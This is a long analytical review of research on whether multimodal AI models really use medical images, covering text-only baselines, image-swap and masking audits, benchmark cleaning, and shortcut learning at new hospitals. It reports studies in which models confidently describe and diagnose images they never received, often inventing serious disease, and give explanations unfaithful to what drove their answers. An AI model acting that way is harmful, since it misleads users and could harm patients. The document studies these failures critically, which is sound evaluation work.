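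Many of these questions include enough text to suggest the diagnosis, so a high score without images is not surprising. The team also used 175 questions that reviewers had judged to need the image. Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 of these correctly (37.7%), compared with the 35 expected from guessing. A model would get this score if it could answer 22% of the questions without the image and picked at random from five options for the rest (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38). The questions may have been in its training data, since the journal publishes them. The options could also reveal some answers, for example if only one is a disease that journals often illustrate. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

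The most informative test replaced the images in 40 questions with images that fitted a different option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. With only 40 questions, the margin of error on the second figure is about 15 points either way. The fall is evidence of a weakness, but the remaining accuracy is evidence that GPT-5 used the images, since a model that relied only on the text would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero. Memorised questions could explain part of the fall, because a remembered answer is right with the original image or no image but wrong after the swap.

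The same team found that small changes to a prompt could alter the answers, and that models gave convincing but flawed explanations.

### When the history is good evidence

Doctors also use the patient's history, and a good vignette legitimately narrows the diagnosis. It would be wrong to call every correct answer without an image a trick. If the image and the history are independent once the disease is known, Bayes' rule combines them as

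odds of A against B after both = odds after the history × P(image | A) / P(image | B).

A model that keeps its answer after an image swap may be weighing the evidence correctly, unless the new image is decisive. Suppose a patient's history makes pneumonia nine times as likely as heart failure, and the X-ray shows a pattern three times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia. The odds are then 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, so a doctor who answers "pneumonia" both before and after seeing the X-ray has made no mistake.

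However, this defence applies only to information about the patient. Models can also exploit the answer options, the wording of the question, and the habits of the people or programs that wrote the test, none of which exist in a clinic. A text-only baseline doesn't separate these cues from the patient's history, so GPT-5's score of 67.6% could mean that it reasons well from histories or that the questions are easy to guess. Repeating the test without the answer options would help to distinguish these explanations.

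Even when a patient's history is legitimate evidence, it isn't always enough for a diagnosis. Suppose the histories of 100 patients point to the right diagnosis in 80 cases. A model that ignores the scans will score 80%, which may look respectable, but it will fail the 20 patients who most needed their scans, because the scans would have changed their diagnoses.

### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

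In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models describe images they were never sent. It has 200 open questions in 20 categories, some medical and others about subjects such as geography and art. Each question refers to an image that isn't attached. For example, one asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

An answer counts as a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt or saying that the description is hypothetical. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants all gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions that are common in tests of multimodal models, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors. The researchers used the models' APIs without a system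 prompt, so the rates may differ in consumer apps, which add their own instructions.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail, such as an invented citation, to an answer about something real. In a mirage, the model bases the rest of the conversation on an input that does not exist.

The invented findings also tended to be serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a non-existent brain MRI, chest X-ray, ECG, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease much more often. These diseases included heart attack, melanoma and other cancers. This may be because published medical images mostly show disease, so a typical description of a medical image mentions something abnormal.

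If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the user would get a detailed reading with no hint that the model had received no image, and this could harm the patient. Uploads do fail, as one did in ClinEdge, and software that passes images between several programs has more points where an image can be lost.

### Assuming an image and being told to guess

Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images in two ways. In mirage mode, the model received the question as if the image were present. In guess mode, the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for the best guess. The model had the same information about the patient in both modes, but its accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three test sets. On MMMU-Pro, a general test covering 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and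 tied for two. A split of 23 to 5 would be very unlikely if the modes were equally accurate (p ≈ 0.001).

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model operates in two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. When it assumes it has an image, it also uses hidden patterns in the test that it would not cite as reasons for its answer. This is plausible, but the instruction to guess may simply have led GPT-5.1 to reason less or give up sooner. The researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, and they call their explanation an inference.

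*Mirage Probes*, a 2026 conference paper, examines the internal activity of two open models. Its researchers paired different wordings of the same question about the same image, where one wording produced a mirage and the other did not. A simple linear classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal activity, but a classifier given only the words could not, so the difference was not just one of vocabulary. The researchers conclude that there are two kinds of mirage: the model either answers with what is likely given the text, or builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. Rewriting test questions could reduce the first kind but not the second. The evidence is limited to these two models, and being able to read a signal with a classifier doesn't prove that the signal causes the answer.

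A text-only baseline depends on the wording of the prompt, and it may be too low if the prompt tells the model to guess. Studies that use such a prompt to remove questions answerable without images will probably miss some.

### Benchmarks that text alone can answer

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy in mirage mode, where it gets no images, divided by its accuracy with images. Across six widely used benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

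These percentages overstate the problem because they don't subtract lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 65% with images and guessed at random without them would still have a mirage score of 50/65, or 77%. Subtracting the chance rate from both figures corrects for this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 67%, but subtracting the 20% chance rate lowers it to 23.9/45.5, or about 52%. Text still accounts for about half of what the model achieves beyond guessing, which is a serious problem for a test of image reading.

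The researchers also state that every model gained less from the images than it scored without them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent with this. On MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, they report that it answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The counts may come from a different run, or the researchers may have assigned them to the wrong models.

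In one experiment, researchers trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back for testing, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled those of models with access to the images.

This shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the text of its questions. Frontier models may not exploit these clues to the same extent, because only the small model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style. The radiologists had no such training either, so their lower score is not evidence that they read X-rays badly. In *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Asadi told Tangermann that models can combine patterns in individual questions, patterns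 across a dataset and knowledge of how common each disease is, while writing as though they had seen the image.

As a remedy, the researchers propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly in mirage mode. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Accuracy on the remaining questions was much lower:

| Model | MedXpertQA-MM, all questions | After B-Clean | MicroVQA, all questions | After B-Clean |
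|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

However, B-Clean removes too many questions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, so the method would delete about half of a test even if every question needed the image.

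Cleaning also changes what a low score means. The models scored 15% to 23% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing would score 20%, but they may still be using the images to some extent. The remaining questions are those that all three models answered wrongly from the text alone, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The researchers recommend the cleaned sets only for ranking the models that took part in the cleaning. Even among those models, the reversal between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM rests on a two-point gap over 514 questions and could be chance.

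### An audit with 2,575 chest X-ray questions

Removing the image shows whether a model can answer correctly without it, but not whether the model uses the right part of the image when it is there. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests this by covering parts of X-rays and by swapping X-rays between patients. The nine systems tested are GPT-5, five other models that accept images, two language models given only text, and RAD-DINO, an image encoder paired with a simple classifier that takes no text input.

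The 2,575 yes-or-no questions come from three sources. For 452 of them, radiologists had drawn a box around a finding. Another 1,400 ask about findings that hospital reports had marked as present or absent. The remaining 723 ask whether a sentence from a report accurately describes the X-ray, and most of these sentences contain a deliberate error. Each model answered every question with the original image and again with another patient's X-ray that had the same label. For the questions with a box, the researchers also covered the box with a black rectangle and, separately, covered an area of the same size in the corner farthest from the box.

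They calculate three rates:

- **Causal grounding rate:** of the answers that were correct on the original image, the share that change when the rectangle covers the finding.
- **Unrelated-image answer rate:** of the answers that were correct on the original image, the share that stay the same after the swap.
- **Irrelevant-mask stability:** the share of answers that stay the same when the rectangle covers the irrelevant corner.

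| System | Accuracy | Causal grounding | Unrelated-image answer rate | Irrelevant-mask stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2% | 33.2% | 80.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 24.5% | 75.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9% | 17.5% | 78.7% | 90.1% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 60.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 58.8% | 6.4% | 82.1% | 99.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3% | 33.5% | 76.5% | 94.4% |
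| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 45.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0% | 40.0% | 84.5% | 56.0% |

GPT-5 had correctly answered 359 of the questions with a box. Covering the finding changed about 88 of those answers, or about 25%. Covering the corner changed 9.7% of its answers, so the location of the rectangle accounts for a difference of about 15 percentage points. Mistral-Small-4-119B has the highest causal grounding rate, but it changed its answers even more often when the rectangle covered the corner than when it covered the finding, so the researchers class it as unstable. They class LLaVA-Med-7B with the two text-only models as ignoring the image, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

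Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses the image, as the researchers argue. MedGemma-27B received no X-rays and still scored higher than two models that did. The mix of questions partly explains this. According to the published counts, the correct answer is "yes" for 1,202 of the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present, and "no" for 603 of the 723 about report sentences. Always answering "yes" to the first type and "no" to the second would give 1,805 correct answers out of 2,575, or 70%, which is higher than any system in the audit scored. The models had no access to these proportions, but any answering habit that happened to match them would have raised their scores.

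On a second collection, CheXpert, the best model beat the text-only baseline by 8.6 points, compared with 5.7 on the first. The researchers think the text-only model's priors fitted the first hospital's data better than the second's.

Low image resolution may also have hurt the models' performance. They received X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. An original of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels has about 150 times as many, so small findings would have disappeared. When the researchers repeated the covering tests at 512 by 512 pixels, no model changed category, although some had as few as 14 usable cases.

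### What a perfect reader would score

A perfect reader would have an unrelated-image answer rate of 100%, because the replacement X-ray shows the same finding, so the correct answer stays the same. A model that did not use the image at all would also have a rate of 100%. GPT-5's rate of 75.4% shows that the image affected its answers, but each changed answer is also an error, because the model was right about one patient and wrong about another with the same label.

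The researchers treat the unchanged answers as ones that GPT-5 could have reached from prior expectations given any compatible image, but a model that judges every X-ray afresh could produce the same result. Suppose such a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 39.4% of the time on the harder half, which gives GPT-5's overall accuracy of 64.7%. If each question stays as easy or as hard after the swap, which keeps the same finding, the model would keep (0.9² + 0.394²)/(0.9 + 0.394) ≈ 75% of its correct answers, almost exactly GPT-5's rate. Swapping in an X-ray from a patient without the finding would be a much better test, and the researchers acknowledge that it would complement theirs. The journal questions with substituted images used this design.

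Covering the finding with a black rectangle also makes the X-ray look unnatural, so a model might change its answer for that reason rather than because the evidence is gone. The rectangle in the corner is meant to control for this, but a corner of a chest X-ray often contains little except shoulder, abdomen or dark background, so covering it probably disturbs the image less than covering part of the heart or lung. An ideal control would cover an equally prominent but healthy region. Editing out the disease to leave a natural-looking X-ray would be better than covering it.

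Some of GPT-5's changes may also be random. The researchers ran each question once and report setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. But Asadi and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface does not allow this setting for reasoning models such as GPT-5. The corner test is subject to the same randomness, so subtracting its 9.7% removes most of it.

A low causal grounding rate is also ambiguous, because the evidence may extend beyond the box. A radiologist checked 120 of the boxes and judged that only 48% contained all the relevant evidence. This included all 15 boxes for an enlarged heart but only one of 15 for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), which spreads widely. Yet MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 70% of its correct answers on oedema when the rectangle covered the box. Since most of those boxes left evidence visible, the model may have reacted partly to the rectangle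 itself.

Two radiologists took the same covering tests on a sample of 80 questions. One scored 81% and had a causal grounding rate of 23%, close to GPT-5's. The other, who scored 59%, never changed an answer when the rectangle covered the finding, and so looks like a model that ignores images if judged by these tests alone. The answer format may explain part of this result, since the tests allowed only "yes" or "no" and the honest response to a covered heart is often "cannot tell".

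The three rates are therefore most convincing when a model is known to have no image, or when its answers change far more for the finding than for the control. They are weak evidence for ranking models between these two cases. The researchers treat GPT-5's rate of 24.5% as a lower bound, and it does not mean that GPT-5 used the image for only a quarter of its answers.

### Portable and standing X-rays

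Hospitals usually take chest X-rays with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front. Patients too ill to stand have theirs taken in bed with a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back. All five systems that the audit classes as using the image had a lower causal grounding rate on these front-to-back X-rays. GPT-5's rate was 22.0% on front-to-back X-rays and 38.9% on back-to-front ones. Gemma-4-26B's rates were 25.1% and 73.0%. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was clear for Gemma, borderline for GPT-5 and not significant for Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma-1.5-4B.

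The researchers conclude that models use the image least for the sickest patients, where mistakes matter most. Another explanation is that very ill patients often have disease in several places, so covering one box leaves more evidence in view. A model that read such X-rays perfectly would keep its answers and get a low grounding rate. Portable X-rays may also show a different mix of findings from back-to-front ones. GPT-5's rate for back-to-front X-rays is based on only about 53 cases, judging by the published percentages. A fairer test would compare the same finding at the same severity in both kinds of X-ray.

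### Changing the text and keeping the image

The opposite experiment is to keep the image and change the text. If a model uses the image, a false statement in the text should not easily change its answer. ClinEdge used one misleading history, and the skin studies used wrong skin-type labels. Buckley and colleagues (2026) report more generally that much of what multimodal models predict from medical images depends on the text.

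Models' explanations may also depend more on the text than on the image. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered both the text and the image in questions about chest X-rays to see how six models' explanations changed. Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image did. A model could mention a planted cue without its answer being grounded, and accurate answers did not always come with good explanations.

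Commercial models scored 25.0% on causal attribution, which broadly measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, and open models scored 1.4%. An automated evaluator gave these scores, but it agreed with four radiologists on this measure about as well as they agreed with each other. With scores this low, a reader can't verify that a model used an X-ray by checking that its explanation mentions the X-ray.

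In Medical-Checklist, a test by Limanond and colleagues, a model must choose between two captions for an image, one of which contains a wrong medical term. The test has 65,464 pairs of captions for 53,556 images, with wrong terms in 15 categories such as body parts, diseases and devices. The four specialised models tested scored 49.7%, 50.1%, 54.3% and 61.8%, against 50% for guessing. The best, M3AE, reached 76% when the wrong term was a diagnostic procedure, such as the type of scan, but only 54% when it was a spatial term such as "left" or "right".

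Some of the failure came from answer formatting rather than medicine. The model LLaVA-Med did not answer in the required format on 51.6% of the questions, and the researchers left these out of its score. After extra training on the format, it answered every question and scored 65%. Adding training on questions about tissue images raised its score to 70%.

Limanond and colleagues argue that nobody could solve their test from the text alone, although most of the false captions are medically absurd. Three of the models process each caption separately, so they can't compare the true one with the false one. LLaVA-Med receives both, and the researchers reason that it would have scored nearly 100% if the text were sufficient. But LLaVA-Med is an old and fairly weak language model. A current frontier model might easily detect from the text alone that a caption about a chest X-ray should not mention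 the hip. Anyone who tests newer models on Medical-Checklist should therefore also run it without the images.

### From image use to accuracy in practice

A changed answer is the strongest evidence these experiments produce. If GPT-5 changes its diagnosis when researchers replace the image, and does so far more often than its answers vary by chance, then the image influenced the diagnosis. The journal questions and the chest X-ray audit both support this for GPT-5, and the wrong-image results from the Japanese examination support it for Gemini 3 Pro. The claim that frontier models merely pretend to look at medical images is therefore too strong. They use the images, but they can also produce a fluent reading without them, and readers often can't tell the two kinds of answer apart by their wording.

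A model can use the image and still misread it. MedGemma-1.5-4B had one of the highest causal grounding rates in the audit but an accuracy of only 55%. Better grounding would not prevent errors in which a model looks at the right part of the image but misjudges what is there, as GPT-5 did with the raised collarbone in Radiology's Last Exam.

An answer based on text can also be correct for most patients, as long as the text is informative and diseases are about as common as in the model's training data. This accuracy can disappear when either condition changes. In the audit, the text-only model performed worse relative to the best multimodal model on a second hospital's data. A patient who uploads a scan and asks "what is this?" also gives the model almost no history to use.

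None of the experiments measured how often patients receive a wrong diagnosis. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. A more useful experiment would use consecutive patients from a clinic, with their real histories and no answer options. It would test the model on each case with the correct image, with no image, and with an image that contradicts the history. The difference between the first two scores would show how much the model gains from images in that clinic. The third score would show how often it overlooks an image that should have changed the diagnosis.

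## Other hospitals, other patients and everyday use

Years before chatbots accepted images, researchers measured how much accuracy image models lose when used at a new hospital. These early studies tested specialised classifiers that are now out of date, but a multimodal model could in principle fail in the same ways.

### A pneumonia classifier at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both hospitals and on X-rays from a hospital system in Indiana, using 158,323 X-rays in all. The neural network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815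 on X-rays from Indiana.

The first figure was high largely because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (about 34%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without considering the lungs, reached an AUC of 0.861. A neural network could easily learn such a rule, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

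Recognising the hospital doesn't help a network rank patients within it. The same pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana. So the score of 0.931 overstated its ability, and it may not have been any worse at recognising pneumonia on Indiana's X-rays.

Networks trained at a single hospital provide better evidence of a real loss. The Mount Sinai network's score fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own X-rays to 0.717 at NIH, and the NIH network's fell from 0.750 on NIH's own X-rays to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Part of the Mount Sinai network's loss probably reflects harder images or less accurate labels at NIH, since even the network trained there scored only 0.750. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a moderate loss.

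Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate at 5%. A network trained with rates of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than a network trained with equal rates, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana.

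### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They used 408 positive X-rays from a public collection, gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

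The classifiers had learned shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in a dataset without being evidence of disease. One was the small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. The researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray without changing the lungs. This raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The researchers tested a single pair of images this way, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of another negative X-ray, where they usually appeared in the positive ones, also raised the predicted odds.

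The researchers tested other explanations for the loss. It was just as large in simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learn shortcuts. It also persisted when they counted an X-ray from Valencia as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

Classifiers trained on the Valencia data also did badly elsewhere. The positive and negative X-rays in that dataset came from the same region, but the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, examined four COVID-19 collections for shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which were curated by medical professionals. One of these, BIMCV, also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive X-rays from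 Valencia. A carefully curated collection may therefore become misleading when researchers add X-rays of healthy patients from somewhere else.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. If COVID-19 patients at both hospitals are more often men, for example, a classifier that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray will gain accuracy at both without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must also examine which features a model uses.

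### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A model can also fail in practice because the images are worse than those in its tests. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used Google's specialised system for diabetic eye disease. According to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could return a result in under 10 minutes, while specialists elsewhere could take up to 10 weeks.

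In the clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of photographs for falling below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delay, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in two hours. But another nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own with the system's help.

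If the system accepts 80% of photographs and is right about 90% of those, about 72% of all photographs get a correct result. An accuracy figure that leaves out rejected photographs would be 90%. Rejecting a blurred photograph is still safer than guessing. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such quality check, and the models in the Mirage study often described images they had never received.

Google's system did better in a later prospective study, in which researchers planned the measurements before seeing the results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* analysed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and retina specialists checked every image. About 32% of patients got a referral, some because their images were unusable or their eyesight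 was poor. The early trouble in the clinics therefore did not rule out the system working in practice.

### Newer classifiers and broader training

Specialised classifiers still lose accuracy at new hospitals. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers trained several types of network on one public chest X-ray collection at a time and tested them on the others. All did well on the collection they were trained on and poorly on the others, so the researchers blame the data more than the design of the networks.

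The networks usually kept their sensitivity but lost specificity. AUC fell less than measures that depend on a threshold or on how common the disease is. This can happen if an unfamiliar scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount. The patients' ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but more healthy patients cross the threshold and get a false alarm. A hospital could correct this fault by choosing a new threshold, if it had enough labelled images of its own.

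Broad training may make multimodal models somewhat less vulnerable. A frontier model learns from many sources and doesn't train only to predict one hospital's labels, so it has less opportunity to learn to associate Mount Sinai X-rays with pneumonia. But *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that text adds another source of local patterns, because hospitals also differ in how they write reports. A model trained on images paired with reports can learn patterns from both that don't hold elsewhere.

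Outsiders also can't make the usual measurement on frontier models. Zech and colleagues compared accuracy at the training hospital with accuracy at a new one, which required knowing which was which. Without a frontier model's training data, outsiders can only compare its accuracy at several hospitals, and a difference might come from the patients, the labels or earlier exposure to the images. DeGrave and colleagues' swap of the side markers avoids this problem because it changes only the suspected shortcut. Researchers could repeat the swap on a frontier model without its training data.

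A hospital that wants to use a model needs to estimate, from a small number of labelled cases, how reliable the model will be on its own patients. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) studied this problem with three vision-language models, including MedGemma 4B, at three institutions. The models judged six findings in up to 4,998 examinations per institution, in written descriptions and in yes-or-no answers. The study compared methods that pool cases from the new hospital and other hospitals against a method that gives the new hospital's cases more weight.

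Suppose a model agrees with radiologists on 90% of 2,000 cases from other hospitals, but on only 140 of 200 cases (70%) at the new one. Simple pooling gives

(1,800 + 140) / (2,000 + 200) ≈ 88%,

which almost hides the local problem. The alternative, called a beta-binomial estimate, uses the other hospitals only to form a starting expectation. If that expectation counts as much as 20 cases, 18 of them correct, the estimate becomes

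(18 + 140) / (20 + 200) ≈ 72%.

The weight of 20 is an assumption for this example. In practice it should depend on how much hospitals differ. If they are all alike, pooling is better because it uses more data.

### Blurred, noisy and compressed images

Researchers can isolate the effect of image quality by damaging an image while keeping the patient and the question the same. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) did this with five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about the original images most accurately, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points, to about 31%, when the images were damaged. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points, the smallest drop of any model. The models' ranking on clean images was a poor guide to their ranking on damaged ones.

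Gemini's 36.1-point loss seems inconsistent with the figure for blur. If no model lost less than 3.1 points, the average loss across the five models was at least (36.1 + 4 × 3.1)/5 ≈ 9.7 points. But blur, the most harmful kind of damage in this test, caused a loss of only about 8 points. The 36.1 points may be Gemini's worst result rather than its average, or the figure for blur may exclude Gemini.

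The models also had to mark where a finding was. General-purpose models scored between 0 and 10% without extra training, while MedGemma 1.5 reached 69.2% after training on the task. But compression and random noise each lowered the scores of the specially trained models by about 33 points. A model that scores close to zero can't drop much further, so a small drop is reassuring only if the model was accurate to begin with.

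Artificial blur also only roughly imitates the effect of a different scanner or an unsteady hand. A new scanner can change contrast, sharpness and noise together, and its software may correct some of the faults that researchers add. Scanning the same patients on two machines would be a more realistic test. Comparing two hospitals can't isolate the scanner's effect, because the patients differ too.

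### RadM-Bench: 360 teaching cases and 360 routine cases

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares public teaching cases with a hospital's routine cases. Its benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 720 cases spread evenly over nine areas of radiology. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online collection. The other half are routine cases in Chinese from one large teaching hospital in China, dated 2022 to 2024. Nearly all involve CT or MRI, and only eight are X-rays alone.

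Each model gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written them, awarded each diagnosis up to 3 points: 1 for the right kind of disease, 2 if it also gave the location or the cause, and 3 if it gave both. They multiplied the points by 1.0 for the top diagnosis, 0.8 for the next, and so on down to 0.2. The highest result was the score for the case. A complete diagnosis in third place would earn 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, more than the 1.0 for a first-place diagnosis that gave only the right kind of disease.

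The ten models are older than today's frontier models. Four were commercial: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. The six open models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, plus Llama 4 Scout and MedGemma 4B. All ten averaged below 1.5. The table shows the commercial models' average scores with the patient's history alone, with images a radiologist had picked, and with the whole scan.

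| Model | Teaching, history | Teaching, picked images | Routine, history | Routine, picked images | Routine, whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

It is hard to tell from these averages how many patients' cases a model got right. A score of 0.79 could mean perfect answers in 26% of cases and zero in the rest, or vague answers in most cases. Wu and colleagues call the scores too low for clinical use, but no radiologists took the test, so it is unclear what a competent doctor would score.

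### Why o3 did worse on routine cases

The researchers report that all four commercial models, when given images, did worse on the routine cases than on the teaching cases. In their figures, the drop is clear only for o3, which lost 0.35 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 0.14. GPT-4o lost 0.04, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.82 on both sets.

The losses on the routine cases also appeared only when the models had images. With the history alone, all four models did slightly better on the routine cases than on the teaching cases, perhaps because the routine histories were about twice as long. Adding images raised o3's score by 0.66 points on the teaching cases but by only 0.20 on the routine ones.

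Several things could explain the gap between teaching cases and routine cases. Eurorad has been online for many years, so the models may have trained on its cases, but the researchers did not test for memorisation. Eurorad's authors also choose images to teach a recognisable pattern, whereas routine patients may have several diseases or borderline findings. A simpler explanation is that a typical teaching case had six images and a typical routine case had two. The researchers did not rerun the teaching cases with only two images each, which would show how much of the gap this explains.

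By contrast, two large open models from Chinese developers did better on the routine cases than on the teaching cases. When given the images, InternVL3-78B scored 0.48 on the teaching cases and 0.75 on the routine ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.59 and 0.71. Both were far behind o3 on the teaching cases but almost matched it on the routine ones. A hospital that chose a model by its score on public cases would have expected a much larger gap between these models and o3.

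### Separating language from clinical content

The two sets differ in language as well as in patients. To separate these effects, the researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the Chinese histories into English and tested all ten models again. All ten scored lower on the translated histories, by 0.03 to 0.19 points, whereas their scores should have risen if Chinese had been holding them back. Nine of the drops were statistically significant. o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40.

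Wu and colleagues conclude that using Chinese did not lower the models' scores. Their result makes a large drop unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one, because translation, as they acknowledge, can lose medical detail. If English had raised a model's score by 0.05 points and lost detail had lowered it by 0.15, the score would still have fallen by 0.10. Translating the English teaching cases into Chinese as well would help separate the two effects, because any detail lost in translation would lower scores in both directions.

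The published scores before translation also match those for the history alone, so the control seems to have tested the text without the images. The losses it was meant to explain occurred only when images were included.

In the same control, translation into English lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 0.18 points, InternVL3-78B's by 0.16 and o3's by 0.19. This weakens the explanation that the Chinese developers' models did well because they understood the histories better, since translation should then have lowered their scores more than o3's.

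### Rare diseases and whole scans in RadM-Bench

Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases and 9% of the routine ones. On the teaching cases with images, all ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. This fits earlier evidence from MMRareBench that rare diseases aren't necessarily hard for models, especially if they have a distinctive appearance that doctors tend to publish.

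The different mix of diseases explains little of o3's lower score on the routine set. On the teaching cases, o3 scored 1.26 on rare diseases and 1.04 on common ones. If only 8.6% of those cases had been rare, as in the routine set, its average would have been 0.086 × 1.26 + 0.914 × 1.04 ≈ 1.06. The mix therefore accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.35 points it lost.

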